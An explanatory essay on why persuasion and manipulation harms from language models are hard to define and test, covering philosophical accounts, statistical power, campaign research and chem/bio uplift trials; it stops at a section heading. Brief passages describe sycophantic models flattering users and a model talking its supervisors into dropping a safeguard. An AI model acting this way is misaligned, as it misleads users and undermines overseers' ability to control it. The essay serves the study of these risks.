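# Persuasion and manipulation harms from language models: why they are hard to test and how safety evaluations treat them

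## What counts as a persuasion harm

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, produce text that can change what people believe and do. People sometimes want this. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) gives the examples of study coaching and weight management, where customers choose to be persuaded for their own good. A persuasion harm occurs when the change, or the way a model causes it, hurts someone.

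Comparing two requests shows why persuasion harms are hard to pin down. In the first, a user asks a model how to carry out one step in making a weapon, and the model answers correctly. The danger is in the answer's content, so a specialist can read it, check whether the step would work, and say what it enables someone to do. The model has given the user operational uplift, meaning a greater ability to carry out a specific harmful task than the same person would have without the model.

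Another user asks for a talk that will persuade a stranger to support a policy, such as a congestion charge for drivers entering a city. The model writes four paragraphs about traffic and air quality. Every sentence may be true, and a newspaper might print the text as an opinion piece. A specialist could search it for a dangerous line and find none. If the talk does harm, the cause is largely outside the text: who delivers it and why, what the stranger does not know, how many other strangers hear a version of it, and what they all do next.

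### Persuasion and its neighbours

El-Sayed and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, distinguish persuasion from other forms of influence. Persuasion shapes a belief or an action in a way the target could, at least in theory, resist. Coercion uses incentives that nobody could be expected to resist, such as an imminent threat of bodily injury, and exploitation takes unjust advantage of someone's circumstances. The researchers focus on persuasion because a system that only writes text has little power to coerce physically.

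Persuasive output is likely to convince people to form, strengthen or change a belief, preference or behaviour, through either rational persuasion or manipulation. Rational persuasion uses relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation misrepresents information or exploits cognitive biases, the predictable errors that come from mental shortcuts, in ways likely to degrade the person's autonomy or the quality of their decision. Deception is manipulation that plants a false belief. Much manipulation involves no falsehood, such as playing on someone's guilt while saying only true things.

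In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) used a stricter version of this scheme in experiments with 10,101 people. In their version, rational persuasion also requires transparent goals, and it succeeds only if the evidence holds up under the listener's scrutiny. They define manipulation as *deliberately* bypassing or weakening a person's capacity to reason.

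The adverb is hard to apply to a language model, because whether a model does anything deliberately is an open question. The 2024 definition depended on an output's likely effect on a reader, so it could apply to a machine whatever the machine intended. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) describes several ways to handle the question. One is to drop intent from the definition. Another is to keep it and conclude that machines do not manipulate, or do so only in a looser sense. A third is to attribute the wrong to designers who took too little care over how their system would influence people. The question matters less in the experiments, because the researchers wrote a covert goal into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation begins.

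Ordinary conversation can also mix rational persuasion with manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. They concede that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice, even if it is useful in theory.

### Rival accounts of manipulation

Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence cross that line. Three of their accounts matter most for language models, and they differ in what an observer would need to know to apply them.

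On the covertness account, which Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defended in 2019, manipulation is hidden influence, which the target is unaware of and could not easily become aware of. Their paper *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019) applies this idea to the use of information technology to covertly influence a person's decisions by finding and exploiting weak points in how that person decides. The account fits the popular image of the manipulator as a puppeteer. It also resolves a dilemma, which Klenk, who rejects the account, uses to explain its appeal in *(Online) manipulation* (2021). When influence is in plain view, it is hard to say what is wrong if the target goes along willingly, and it looks like coercion if the target goes along unwillingly. Defining manipulation as hidden influence distinguishes it from both cases.

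Much manipulation happens in the open. Klenk's counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden is the guilt trip, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds nagging and peer pressure, which are hard for their targets to miss. Some defenders of the view reply that only the *intention* has to be hidden. But a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone doesn't hide the purpose of the nagging.

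Robert Noggle defines manipulation as an attempt to make someone's mental states, such as beliefs, desires and emotions, fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should be on what matters for the choice at hand. The standard example is Shakespeare's Iago, who feeds Othello false beliefs and unwarranted suspicions. Philosophers who share this view disagree about whether the mental state must actually be faulty or only seem faulty to the influencer. This difference is important for language models because the second version requires the model to have a view about which beliefs are faulty. The account also has difficulty with peer pressure, because someone who gives in to friends need not believe anything false. In his newer "Mistake Account" (2025), Noggle tries to cover such cases by treating manipulation as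 inducing a mistake, which may be a faulty mental state or a choice against one's own better judgement. It is still disputed whether pressure works by causing people to choose against their better judgement.

Michael Klenk looks instead at why the influencer chose a particular method. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, counts influence as manipulative when it aims at a goal and the aim of showing the target reasons does not explain the choice of means. He used to call this carelessness, but switched to "indifference" because a manipulator may plan with great care. The view does not require human-like intention. It covers a video recommender whose function is to keep people watching, since nothing in its selection depends on whether a viewer has any reason to watch the next clip. That makes the view the most natural fit for machines, but Klenk himself warns that it could classify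 too many generative AI systems as manipulative. He has only an initial idea of how to apply the test, which is to compare the method a system chose with the one it would have chosen in order to reveal reasons.

### True facts from one side

The accounts disagree about a case that language models can easily produce. Suppose the model arguing for the congestion charge makes no threats and tells the stranger only true things, such as that traffic fell in one city and the air got cleaner in another. It leaves out the fact that night-shift workers with no bus home bore much of the cost.

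El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking in their catalogue of persuasive mechanisms. They group it with default settings and with anchoring, the pull of whatever figure or suggestion a person meets first. They give the group an intermediate risk of harm because anyone who passes on information has to select and arrange it. In their view, selection becomes manipulative when it exploits biases to conceal the most relevant information or distract from it. Leaving out the night-shift workers' costs therefore counts against the congestion talk if those costs are among the most important facts in the decision. If the costs were trivial, the talk may pass as rational persuasion.

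Akbulut and colleagues' definition points towards manipulation wherever the model hides its goal, because rational persuasion requires transparent goals. Their measurements are another matter. They count eight manipulative tactics:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- speaking ill of an out-group
- making people doubt their surroundings
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
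- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

The list does not include selective use of true facts, so a calm and wholly one-sided advocate could score zero. The comparison group in the experiments read information cards with no AI involved, but those cards also favoured one side, so any effect of one-sidedness was present in every arm of the study.

On the covertness account, manipulation depends on disclosure. If a model says it is arguing for the charge, the stranger can look for the other side, much as a juror knows what a defence lawyer is for. If the model says the same things while posing as a neutral guide and following instructions the stranger cannot see, its influence is hidden. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum also require that the influence exploit a vulnerability in how the person decides, and a habit of trusting apparently neutral sources would plausibly qualify.

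Disclosure matters less on Noggle's account. Each belief the stranger forms is true, but they may also wrongly conclude that there are no strong arguments against the charge. They may focus on minor benefits and overlook a serious drawback. An advocate can aim for that result whether or not they disclose their role.

On Klenk's account, whether the conversation is manipulative depends on why the model picked these facts. If it picked them to show the stranger the reasons in favor of the charge, the conversation is not manipulative. If it picked them because they persuade strangers, the conversation is manipulative, and it would still be so if the model had presented both sides only because testing showed that balance was more persuasive. Klenk borrows an example from the philosopher Moti Gorin, in which a politician gives voters good arguments only because good arguments happen to win elections.

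So on any of these views, a reader cannot tell from the transcript alone whether something counts as a persuasion harm. Depending on the view, they would also need to know which facts the model left out and how much they matter, what the stranger understood about the speaker, or what drove the selection. The specialist assessing the weapon instructions could find most of the necessary information in the text itself.

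### Process harm and outcome harm

Researchers who test models have no agreed definition of persuasion harm, so they separate two kinds. Process harm is the wrong that a manipulative method does to a person, whether or not the method succeeds. Outcome harm is the damage to a person or to others that follows from a change in that person's beliefs or behaviour.

Whether persuasion uses a sound process doesn't determine whether its outcome is good. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a person who develops an eating disorder after a model rationally persuades them to eat more healthily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the reverse example, in which a friend uses a manipulative tactic to stop a woman from going back to an abusive partner she has freely decided to leave. Public explanations tend to omit these mixed cases. For example, King's *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*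 (Google DeepMind, 2026) contrasts a model that gives facts for a good healthcare decision with one that uses fear to push a person into a bad one. Pairing the honest method with the good outcome makes the distinction look easier than it is.

El-Sayed and colleagues argue for putting more effort into the process of persuasion, because its outcomes depend heavily on the person. Advice to track calories may help one user reach a healthy weight and endanger another who is already underweight, and a developer can seldom tell in advance which user is which. A model's methods are easier to observe, and people are more likely to choose badly after a model has undermined their reasoning. They also claim a widespread consensus that manipulation in itself wrongs people.

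Akbulut and colleagues' statement that manipulation *always* creates process harm is somewhat too strong as a general claim. It is best read as a consequence of their narrow definition, which counts only influence that subverts reasoning as manipulation. Many philosophers do hold that manipulation is *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that it always counts against an action even when something weightier justifies it. Sarah Buss disputes the usual reason given for this, that manipulation damages autonomy. She argues that a manipulated person still makes a choice, and that some manipulation, as in courtship, is benign or even valuable. Shlomo Cohen goes further and denies that manipulation is even typically bad, since so much of it only smooths over social awkwardness.

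The paper uses a measurable proxy for each kind of harm because it cannot measure the harms directly. The proxy for process harm is propensity, or how often a model uses manipulative methods under given instructions, calculated as the share of its responses that contain at least one of the eight tactics. The proxy for outcome harm is efficacy, or how far a model changes the beliefs or behaviour of the people it talks to, compared with what would have happened without the model. In the experiments, a high score on one did not consistently go with a high score on the other.

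Propensity and efficacy are both imperfect proxies for harm. Propensity misses one-sided advocacy, and it may also overcount, because some appeals to fear are fair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, for example, that graphic warnings about smoking are not obviously manipulative. Efficacy measures whether people were persuaded, but not whether this harmed them. In the investment task, some models argued for a stable fund and others for a risky one, and a participant who switched to either counted as a success for the model. The researchers had an ethical reason not to measure harm directly, since that would have meant inflicting real losses on volunteers. They call the measure "persuasive" efficacy because it combines the effects of manipulative tactics and ordinary argument.

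### Routes to harm

Persuasion can lead to harm along at least four routes, which differ in who wants the result and who ends up persuaded.

- A campaign uses models on the public. When the campaign is coordinated and usually covert, researchers call it an influence operation. The model may chat with voters itself or write text that people pass on word for word. El-Sayed and colleagues cover both, and they leave out general advice on how to be persuasive.
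- A fraudster uses a model on a victim. Klenk's example is a distressing message that a criminal fabricates with generative AI. The fraudster does not care about the false belief for its own sake, only about the money.
- A model misleads its own user and nobody asked it to. One form is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. El-Sayed and colleagues link it to training on human feedback, which can teach a model to adapt to what users prefer. The harm may then come from a belief that the user already held and now holds more firmly.
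- A model sways the people who supervise it. Engineers and evaluators rely partly on a model's own explanations when they decide whether to release it, restrict it or let it continue a task. If it talked one of them into dropping a safeguard, a change of mind in a single person could be enough, and the damage might come much later from whatever the safeguard would have stopped.

El-Sayed and colleagues give three reasons why generative AI changes the risk. A model can adjust its approach to each reply, it can work in small steps over a long conversation, and humans review very little of what models and users say to each other. The first two reasons apply to chatbots but barely to printed campaign leaflets, so evidence about one does not automatically apply to the other.

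The experiments by Akbulut and colleagues most resemble the cases of the campaign and the fraudster, because someone had given the model a hidden goal in every AI condition. Even in the milder condition, where the instructions named no manipulative tactics and told the model not to deceive, it had a side to argue for. This differs considerably from a model misleading a user unprompted. The participants came from crowdworking platforms, so the results also provide little evidence about engineers who know the system and have reason to distrust it.

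## Why claims about persuasion harm are hard to refute

Readers can rarely tell from a transcript whether a conversation did harm. People who say a model is dangerously persuasive and people who say it is harmless therefore both need other evidence, and both can usually explain away a result they dislike.

### What it takes to refute a claim

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in 1934 that a scientific claim must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would count against it. He admired Einstein's prediction that the sun's gravity bends starlight by a specific amount, because observations during the 1919 eclipse could have shown it was wrong. He contrasted it with Alfred Adler's psychology, which could use feelings of inferiority to explain equally well why one man drowns a child and another dies trying to save one.

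Warnings about persuasive AI often take a form that Popper thought no observation could refute. An example is "Some model, used in some way on some group of people, could do severe damage." However many trials find no harm, other models, uses or groups remain untested. By contrast, a single sound counterexample would refute the claim "Every model of this size shifts opinion by at least one point." The warning may still be true, and sensible people act on similar warnings about untested drugs. But a null result cannot refute it until someone specifies which model, which people and how much damage.

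Even a specific claim can't be tested on its own. The physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics in 1906, and the philosopher Willard Quine extended it to knowledge in general in 1951. A claim predicts an observation only when combined with other assumptions. If the observation doesn't occur, the claim or at least one of the assumptions must be false, but logic alone doesn't show which.

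Suppose someone claims that a certain model can raise support for a congestion charge by three points, and an experiment finds no change. The researchers may have written a weak prompt, recruited people who had already made up their minds, or cut the conversations short. Anyone who believes the claim can blame one of these. If the experiment finds a large change instead, a sceptic can object that the researchers paid people to read every message, presented no opposing arguments, and surveyed them minutes later.

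Blaming a side assumption is sometimes right. In the 1840s, astronomers kept Newton's theory despite Uranus's odd orbit by supposing that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and they then found Neptune close to where calculations had placed it. Urbain Le Verrier, who had done one of those calculations, later proposed another planet to explain Mercury's orbit. Astronomers never found it, and Einstein's theory explained the orbit without it. Both proposals were fair because astronomers could check them. Someone who blames the prompt or the sample for a failed persuasion experiment should likewise say what a better experiment would look like and accept its result.

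### No fixed set of dangerous outputs

To test whether a model gives out something dangerous, an evaluator needs a description of the dangerous thing, and for persuasion nobody has one. A list of falsehoods would miss too much. Simon and Altay (2025) argue in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that people have overestimated the influence of generative AI on elections, and part of their case is that propagandists hardly need better fakes. They note that far-right politicians use true news stories about crimes by individual immigrants to support unfounded claims about migrants in general. A model could supply such stories and still pass any test for false statements. If a model passes a persuasion test, a critic can therefore always reply that the list was incomplete.

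Tests that count changed minds instead of bad sentences measure how persuasive a model is, but not whether the changes were harmful. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites one experiment in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs and another in which it persuaded people to give them up. Which of these was harmful depends mostly on whether the conspiracy is real. Some beliefs are easy to check, but a dispute over a congestion charge is partly about whose costs matter more, and there may be no fact that would settle it.

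Whether persuasion is harmful also depends on consent. A chatbot could be equally effective at persuading a smoker who asks it to talk them into quitting and a voter who doesn't know it is working for a campaign.

The effect also depends on who is listening. Simon and Altay cite a study in which repeated exposure to false statements by Donald Trump increased belief in them among Republicans and decreased it among Democrats. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) describes a similar split in North Carolina in 2016. Canvassers left flyers attacking the Republican governor for supporting a law about which bathrooms transgender people could use. Black voters appeared to become more favourable to his Democratic opponent, while white voters appeared to become less so. An average over both groups would have hidden much of this difference,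 which the canvassing organisation had not expected.

So an average effect of zero does not show that nobody's views changed. But researchers can abuse this point by searching for subgroups that responded. A researcher who checks twenty groups at the usual 5% significance level should expect about one false positive even if the message does nothing. When Kalla and Broockman pooled earlier experiments, they guarded against this by using the overall average from any study whose researchers had picked out responsive subgroups after the fact.

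### Small effects on many people

A campaign can change an outcome without changing many minds, but researchers need very large samples to detect an effect that small.

Suppose about half of the people in a study would support a candidate anyway. If support counts as 1 and opposition as 0, individual answers have a standard deviation of 0.5. With n people in each of two groups, the standard error of the difference between the groups (the typical size of the gap that chance alone produces) is 0.5 × √(2/n). To meet the usual 5% significance level, a difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of clearing that bar, the true difference d has to be larger by another 0.84, or 2.80 standard errors in all. Solving for n gives

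n = 2 × 2.80² × 0.5² / d² ≈ 3.9 / d²

| True difference between the groups | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,600 |
| 2 points | 9,800 |
| 1 point | 39,000 |
| 0.5 points | 157,000 |
| 0.1 points | 3.9 million |

Because d is squared, an effect ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many people.

A campaign might work only on the 5% of voters who are undecided and pay little attention to the news, shifting this group by 2 points. The shift across the whole electorate would then be 0.05 × 2, or 0.1 points. If researchers could identify the susceptible voters in advance, they would need 9,800 of them in each group and would have to screen about 390,000 people to find them. Otherwise, they would need 3.9 million people in each group. Yet the effect could decide an election. In Florida in 2000, 537 votes out of about six million separated the presidential candidates,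 and a shift of 0.1 points would have moved about 6,000 voters from one to the other.

Better study designs reduce the required sample sizes. If researchers survey people beforehand, and the earlier answers account for three-quarters of the variation in the later ones, they need only a quarter as many people. Detecting the 0.1-point shift would still take nearly a million people per group.

Advertisers have the same problem, with more money at stake and better data. In *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Lewis and Rao (2015) analysed 25 field experiments with large American retailers and brokerages. Most of the experiments reached millions of customers, yet the median confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide, enough to include both a 50% loss and a 50% profit.

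This is because spending varies enormously from customer to customer. *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013), an earlier working paper on the same experiments, describes a representative campaign in which customers spent an average of $7, with a standard deviation of $75. The ads had to raise spending by 35 cents per person to earn a 25% return. An experiment with two million people, half of whom saw the ads, would have about a 95% chance of detecting that the campaign had any effect. With 200,000 people, it would miss the effect 74% of the time.

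That 35-cent effect is 0.0047 standard deviations. A 0.1-percentage-point shift in votes is only 0.002 standard deviations, so it is harder to detect than an effect that most advertisers already cannot detect. Political researchers also cannot look up how a person voted, whereas a shop can look up what a customer bought.

Comparing people who happened to see the message with people who did not doesn't solve the problem. Lewis and Rao consider an ad that costs half a cent to show and earns $30 in profit from each sale it causes, so it breaks even if one viewer in 6,000 buys because of it. If the people shown the ad were already ten percentage points more likely to buy than everyone else, that difference would be 600 times the effect the ad needs to break even. People who choose to discuss an election with a chatbot probably differ from people who don't by far more than a tenth of a percentage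 point, so usage records alone cannot establish whether the chatbot influenced them.

### How much is too much

Even when an effect is measured perfectly, people can disagree about whether it is bad enough to worry about. Kalla and Broockman estimate that campaign contact in the two months before a general election persuades about one voter in 800, which they call "substantively zero". That is a fair description if the question is whether campaigns can manipulate the public at will, but persuading one voter in 800 is more than enough to change the result in a state as close as Florida was in 2000.

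The same disagreement arises over a much larger study, which Simon and Altay cite. Aggarwal and colleagues showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months. The ads had small effects on turnout, distinguishable from zero but far below what pundits tend to assume. This result is consistent with both the sceptics' view that the effects are minimal and the worriers' view that they are real.

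Attitude scales make it even harder to say what counts as severe, because very different changes can produce the same average. An average shift of one point on a scale from 0 to 100 could mean that everybody moved very slightly, or that two people in every hundred moved from the middle to the far end while the rest stayed where they were. If the belief in question leads to violence, those two people pose most of the danger.

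A claim that persuasion is a *severe* risk needs a threshold, meaning an amount of harm in a stated unit, such as votes moved, money lost or people hurt within a year. Developers whose safety frameworks track only measurable risks have to choose one. If nobody states the threshold before the experiment, each side can set it just above or below the result afterwards.

### A world already full of persuasion

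Even without a language model, voters in an election face many other attempts to persuade them. Campaigns and their allies spent more than $15 billion in the 2024 American election cycle, including $1.35 billion on online ads with Google and Meta in the presidential race, according to figures that Simon and Altay cite. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues more generally that organisations are adding generative AI to processes that were already complex, which makes it hard to trace a change in results back to the AI.

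Researchers can create a cleaner baseline in an experiment, but what they learn depends on which baseline they choose. Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants chat with a model about a neutral topic and others talk with human persuaders, including professional canvassers and champion debaters. The comparison with the neutral chat shows whether a model can persuade at all. A campaign manager would want the comparison with the canvassers, because the campaign could use canvassers anyway. A model could do very well on the first comparison and add nothing on the second, so "AI persuasion works" and "AI persuasion changes little" could both be true of the same data.

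If two rival campaigns used equally persuasive models on the same voters, their effects might cancel out and leave the vote unchanged. An unsurprising election result is therefore weak evidence that the models had no power to persuade. Kalla and Broockman avoid this problem by relying on experiments that assign *individual* voters to groups at random, since an opponent who does not know which voters are in which group cannot respond to the message in only one of them.

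Kalla and Broockman point out that their method has a different limit. Most field experiments measure the effect of one additional contact, but many contacts whose effects are each too small to detect could add up. They suggest measuring the total effect by randomising whole campaign strategies across legislative districts. However, a country has far fewer districts than voters, and a party would have to let chance decide where and how it campaigned.

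### Victims who may not notice

People generally find out when a fraudster has emptied their account. But when a hidden persuader changes someone's opinion, that person may believe they just thought the matter over, and so never file a complaint. Complaint records can therefore be evidence of some harm, but a low number of complaints doesn't mean there was little.

Asking people directly is not much better. Simon and Altay report much larger effects in studies that ask participants to rate how persuasive a message is than in studies that measure whether anyone's attitude changed, partly because people give higher ratings to messages they already agree with. People also tend to think others are more easily swayed than they are (the third-person effect). A survey about AI manipulation could therefore find that many people are alarmed by it but almost none say it has happened to them, whatever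 the true number of victims.

This obstacle is easier to overcome than the others, because a randomised experiment can detect influence by comparing two groups, even if nobody in either group notices it. It remains a problem for claims about manipulation outside experiments that is so subtle that no victim notices it and no comparison is possible. Unless whoever makes such a claim names another effect the manipulation would have, such as a change in spending or turnout, no evidence could count against the claim.

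### The sceptics' version of the problem

Sceptics often answer these worries with the minimal-effects thesis, the view that political campaigns change very few votes. It goes back to studies of American voters in the 1940s, and its best modern support comes from Kalla and Broockman. They pooled 40 field experiments and added nine of their own, conducted by Working America, a door-to-door canvassing organisation. In the existing experiments, the average shift was 0.13 percentage points, or about one voter in 800, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.29 to 0.55.

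That interval rules out an average effect of a full point from the kinds of contact studied, mostly mail, phone calls and visits, but not an average effect of 0.1 points. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, researchers would need roughly 36 times as much statistical information. The evidence therefore supports zero as the best estimate but does not establish that the effect is zero.

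Kalla and Broockman also explain why the effects should be small. By the time of a general election, voters have heard most of the arguments and can learn most of what they want to know from the party label next to each name. If they are right, persuasion should work better where there is no party label, and contact early in a general election campaign should work only briefly. The evidence mostly fits. Contact moved votes on ballot measures, which carry no party label, by about 3 points. In Ohio in 2016, canvassing in late August and early September raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate by about 6 points when Working America surveyed voters soon afterwards. By election day the effect was no longer measurable, and repeating the programme in the autumn had no measurable effect. The evidence on party primaries is weaker than the paper suggests, because the interval around the pooled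 estimate of 4.5 points includes zero.

So this is a falsifiable theory, and parts of it could easily have failed. The trouble starts with the exceptions. Three studies did find persuasion close to a general election:

- In Oregon in 2008, a group mailed voters who supported abortion rights to tell them that their Republican senator did not consistently share their view. The mailing moved their votes by about 4 points.
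- In North Carolina in 2016, the flyers about the bathroom law appeared to help the Democratic candidate once Working America had dropped many white voters from its lists.
- In Ohio in the same year, canvassing moved the presidential vote by nearly 3 points after Working America had used an experiment to choose its targets.

Kalla and Broockman warn that all three results could be flukes. They also describe them as "proving the rule", because in each case a campaign had spent heavily on finding persuadable voters and was opposing an unusual candidate. They may be right, but "unusual" is vague. They count the Ohio result as exceptional partly because Trump's positions were out of step with his party. He was the Republican nominee again in 2020 and 2024, and the theory doesn't settle whether those elections were unusual too. Someone who repeats the popular version, that campaign effects are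 *always* minimal, can dismiss every counterexample as too early, too well targeted, or about the wrong sort of candidate. Alarmists do the same when they blame a null result on the prompt.

The exceptions matter for AI because how often they occur depends on cost. In a summary for campaigns, Kalla and Broockman (2017) report that using experiments to choose whom to visit gained Working America 5.6 extra votes per 100 conversations in one state's presidential race, compared with targeting based on polls, past experience and intuition. They expect such successes to be rare because few campaigns can afford the research. If software made it cheap to find persuadable voters and talk to them, cost would no longer keep these successes rare. The older experiments cannot show whether software can do this, so it needs to be tested.

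Simon and Altay think this is unlikely, for reasons beyond the history of campaign mail. People have limited attention, so producing more messages does not get more of them read. People who consume misinformation mostly seek it out, and it was already plentiful before chatbots. Data on individual voters are patchy, and campaigns still have to pay to reach people on the big platforms, even if a model writes the message cheaply. Campaigns are also slow to change. A report on the 2024 elections by Higher Ground Labs, a group aligned with the Democrats, found that most campaign teams used AI for routine work such as drafting emails. Simon and Altay accept that conversations with language models can change people's opinions, but they note that the evidence comes from paid study participants and that campaigns currently find it easier to scale up traditional methods.

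One could reply that all this describes people who did not yet talk to chatbots much. Simon and Altay report that 7% of people used generative AI for news in 2025, and they expect that share to grow. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people now talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, some of them about politics, and cite reports that campaigns and covert influence operations use AI for two-way conversations with voters. Brookings' *Misunderstood mechanics* argues that people probably overestimated the effect of online misinformation and could be making the same mistake about AI, but that the earlier overestimate does not show that AI will make no difference.

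Door-to-door canvassing in the last weeks before a general election failed, on average, to persuade voters, even though canvassers talked with them in person about the issue each voter named as most important. This weakens another reply, which is that chatbots should persuade better than leaflets because they hold conversations. Anyone who expects chatbots to succeed in those weeks should name an advantage they have over canvassers, such as more facts per minute or more patience, and then test whether it helps.

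Simon and Altay concluded that the outsized effects predicted for 2024 did not happen, but we can't compare the 2024 elections with the same elections held without generative AI. Observers would probably have noticed if AI had swung a national vote by ten points, so the conclusion counts heavily against the most dramatic forecasts. But it is almost no evidence about whether AI shifted the vote by a tenth of a point in a close state. It also doesn't cover fraud, or a model that persuades one supervisor to drop a safeguard, because party loyalty doesn't protect people from either.

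### Claims narrow enough to fail

The solution is to replace "AI persuasion is dangerous" and "AI persuasion is overblown" with narrower claims that specify a comparison, an effect size and a date. If a narrow claim fails, the broad one may still be true, but its defenders have to give up one explanation of how the harm would occur and offer another.

To refute a claim that an effect is at least 2 points, for example, researchers need a confidence interval that lies wholly below 2. A statistically nonsignificant result isn't enough, because a small study can fail to detect even a large effect. Researchers should also preregister the study, which means publishing the hypothesis and planned analysis before collecting data, so that nobody can later change what counts as a refutation.

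Take the claim that *personalisation is the main lever*, meaning that it adds more to a model's persuasive power than any other feature. A good test would give some people a message tailored to their own profile, others one tailored to a stranger's profile, and others a generic one. The stranger's version is needed because tailoring might improve a text merely by making it more specific. The experiment also has to vary the alternatives, such as the size of the model or the number of facts it uses, because the claim fails if one of these reliably adds more than personalisation does. Researchers would have to measure people's attitudes before and after reading the messages instead of asking them to rate the messages.

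Hackenburg and colleagues preregistered the claim that models beat experts, and their experiments ruled out many of the usual excuses for a human loss in advance. They hired 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. To give them time and motivation to prepare, the researchers provided three weeks' notice, about eight hours of paid research and prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters chose the topics by vote. In a later round, 43 of them practised against the AI and could see what it would have written in their place. A tie or a win for the debaters would have counted against the claim for written conversations of this kind. The tests on attitudes and donations were all in text, so a defender of human persuaders could still argue that they do better face to face, but would have to say that the argument is limited to that setting.

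To test whether *effects last*, researchers have to say how long. A fraud may only work if the victim stays convinced for an hour, while a campaign that advertises in June needs the effect to last until November. The claim might be that at least half of the initial change remains after a month. Researchers would then survey both groups again after a month, and the claim would fail if the interval for the remaining share lay below one half. The second survey is necessary because effects can fade quickly. Television ads for Rick Perry, then governor of Texas, raised his support by about 5 points, but the gain was gone within a week. Researchers would also have to check that people had not dropped out of the two groups at different rates, because losing the people who changed their minds back would make the effect look more lasting than it was.

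The claim that *laboratory effects appear in the field*, where nobody pays people to listen, is the hardest to test. Suppose a chatbot moves paid participants by 10 points, but only 3% of invited voters talk to it. The average effect across everyone invited would be 0.3 points, and by the formula above, a study would need about 436,000 people in each group to detect it.

Researchers could run a cheaper test by adapting the design of Kalla and Broockman's canvassing experiments. Canvassers began every visit with the same words, established who had answered the door, and only then delivered either the political message or a placebo on another subject. A chatbot could also open every conversation the same way, with the software choosing the topic at random once a person has replied. Researchers would need only about 400 people in each group to detect a 10-point effect among those who reply.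 The claim would fail if the confidence interval lay well below 10 points. If the interval included 10, researchers would still have to multiply the effect by the share of people who reply before drawing any conclusions about an election.

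## How chemical and biological uplift is measured, and where persuasion differs

People who test whether models can help with chemical or biological weapons start from narrower claims than most people who worry about persuasion. They do so because they first write a threat model, which describes who would cause the harm, by what steps, to whom and at what scale. For example, it might describe someone with an undergraduate science degree trying to make a known agent, and divide the attempt into planning, obtaining materials, production and release.

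An attacker has to get through every stage. If a novice has a 1% chance of managing production, the whole attack has at most a 1% chance of succeeding, however much a model helps with the planning. Evaluators therefore look for bottlenecks, the stages where most attempts would fail, and ask whether a model makes those easier.

### From exam questions to trials

In the cheapest test, evaluators ask the model specialist questions and compare its score with that of human experts. While models scored below experts, this helped to rule out danger. But by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model was outscoring 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a post from METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models. A high score doesn't show that a novice could use the model to do anything, so evaluators mostly learn from it that they need a harder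 test.

Developers also use red teaming, in which specialists probe the model for dangerous help and grade what they get. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety report published with the model, describes a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights that a world-leading expert could give). Biology experts gave the model a median of 2. Two of the chemistry experts thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and another gave it 0. Expert ratings draw on experience that exams don't capture, but a small panel can disagree widely.

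An uplift study tests people instead of the model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such evaluations, describes participants attempting difficult tasks with and without AI assistance. Uplift is either the difference p₁ − p₀ or the ratio p₁ / p₀, where p₁ is the share of people who succeed with the model and p₀ is the share who succeed without it. The two measures can give very different impressions. Rises from 1% to 4% and from 50% to 53% are both differences of 3 percentage points, but the ratio is 4 in the first case and 1.06 in the second.

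*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies that AI access improves performance, which the evidence does not always support. A model that gives confident but wrong advice could produce negative uplift.

Most early studies asked people to write plans. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) summarises an Anthropic study in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which lists past studies, gives uplift ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. A 2024 OpenAI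 trial of GPT-4, with 50 experts and 50 students, found at most mild uplift, which was not statistically significant.

A person with a good plan may still lack the skill to carry it out. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) distinguishes knowledge-based uplift from "real uplift", which includes the practical skill that people normally acquire over years at the bench. That study was a pilot, too small to be conclusive. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports the strongest result for knowledge-based uplift. On biology tasks done at a computer, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. On many tests, though, the models did better alone than with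 a novice using them.

### A null result from the laboratory

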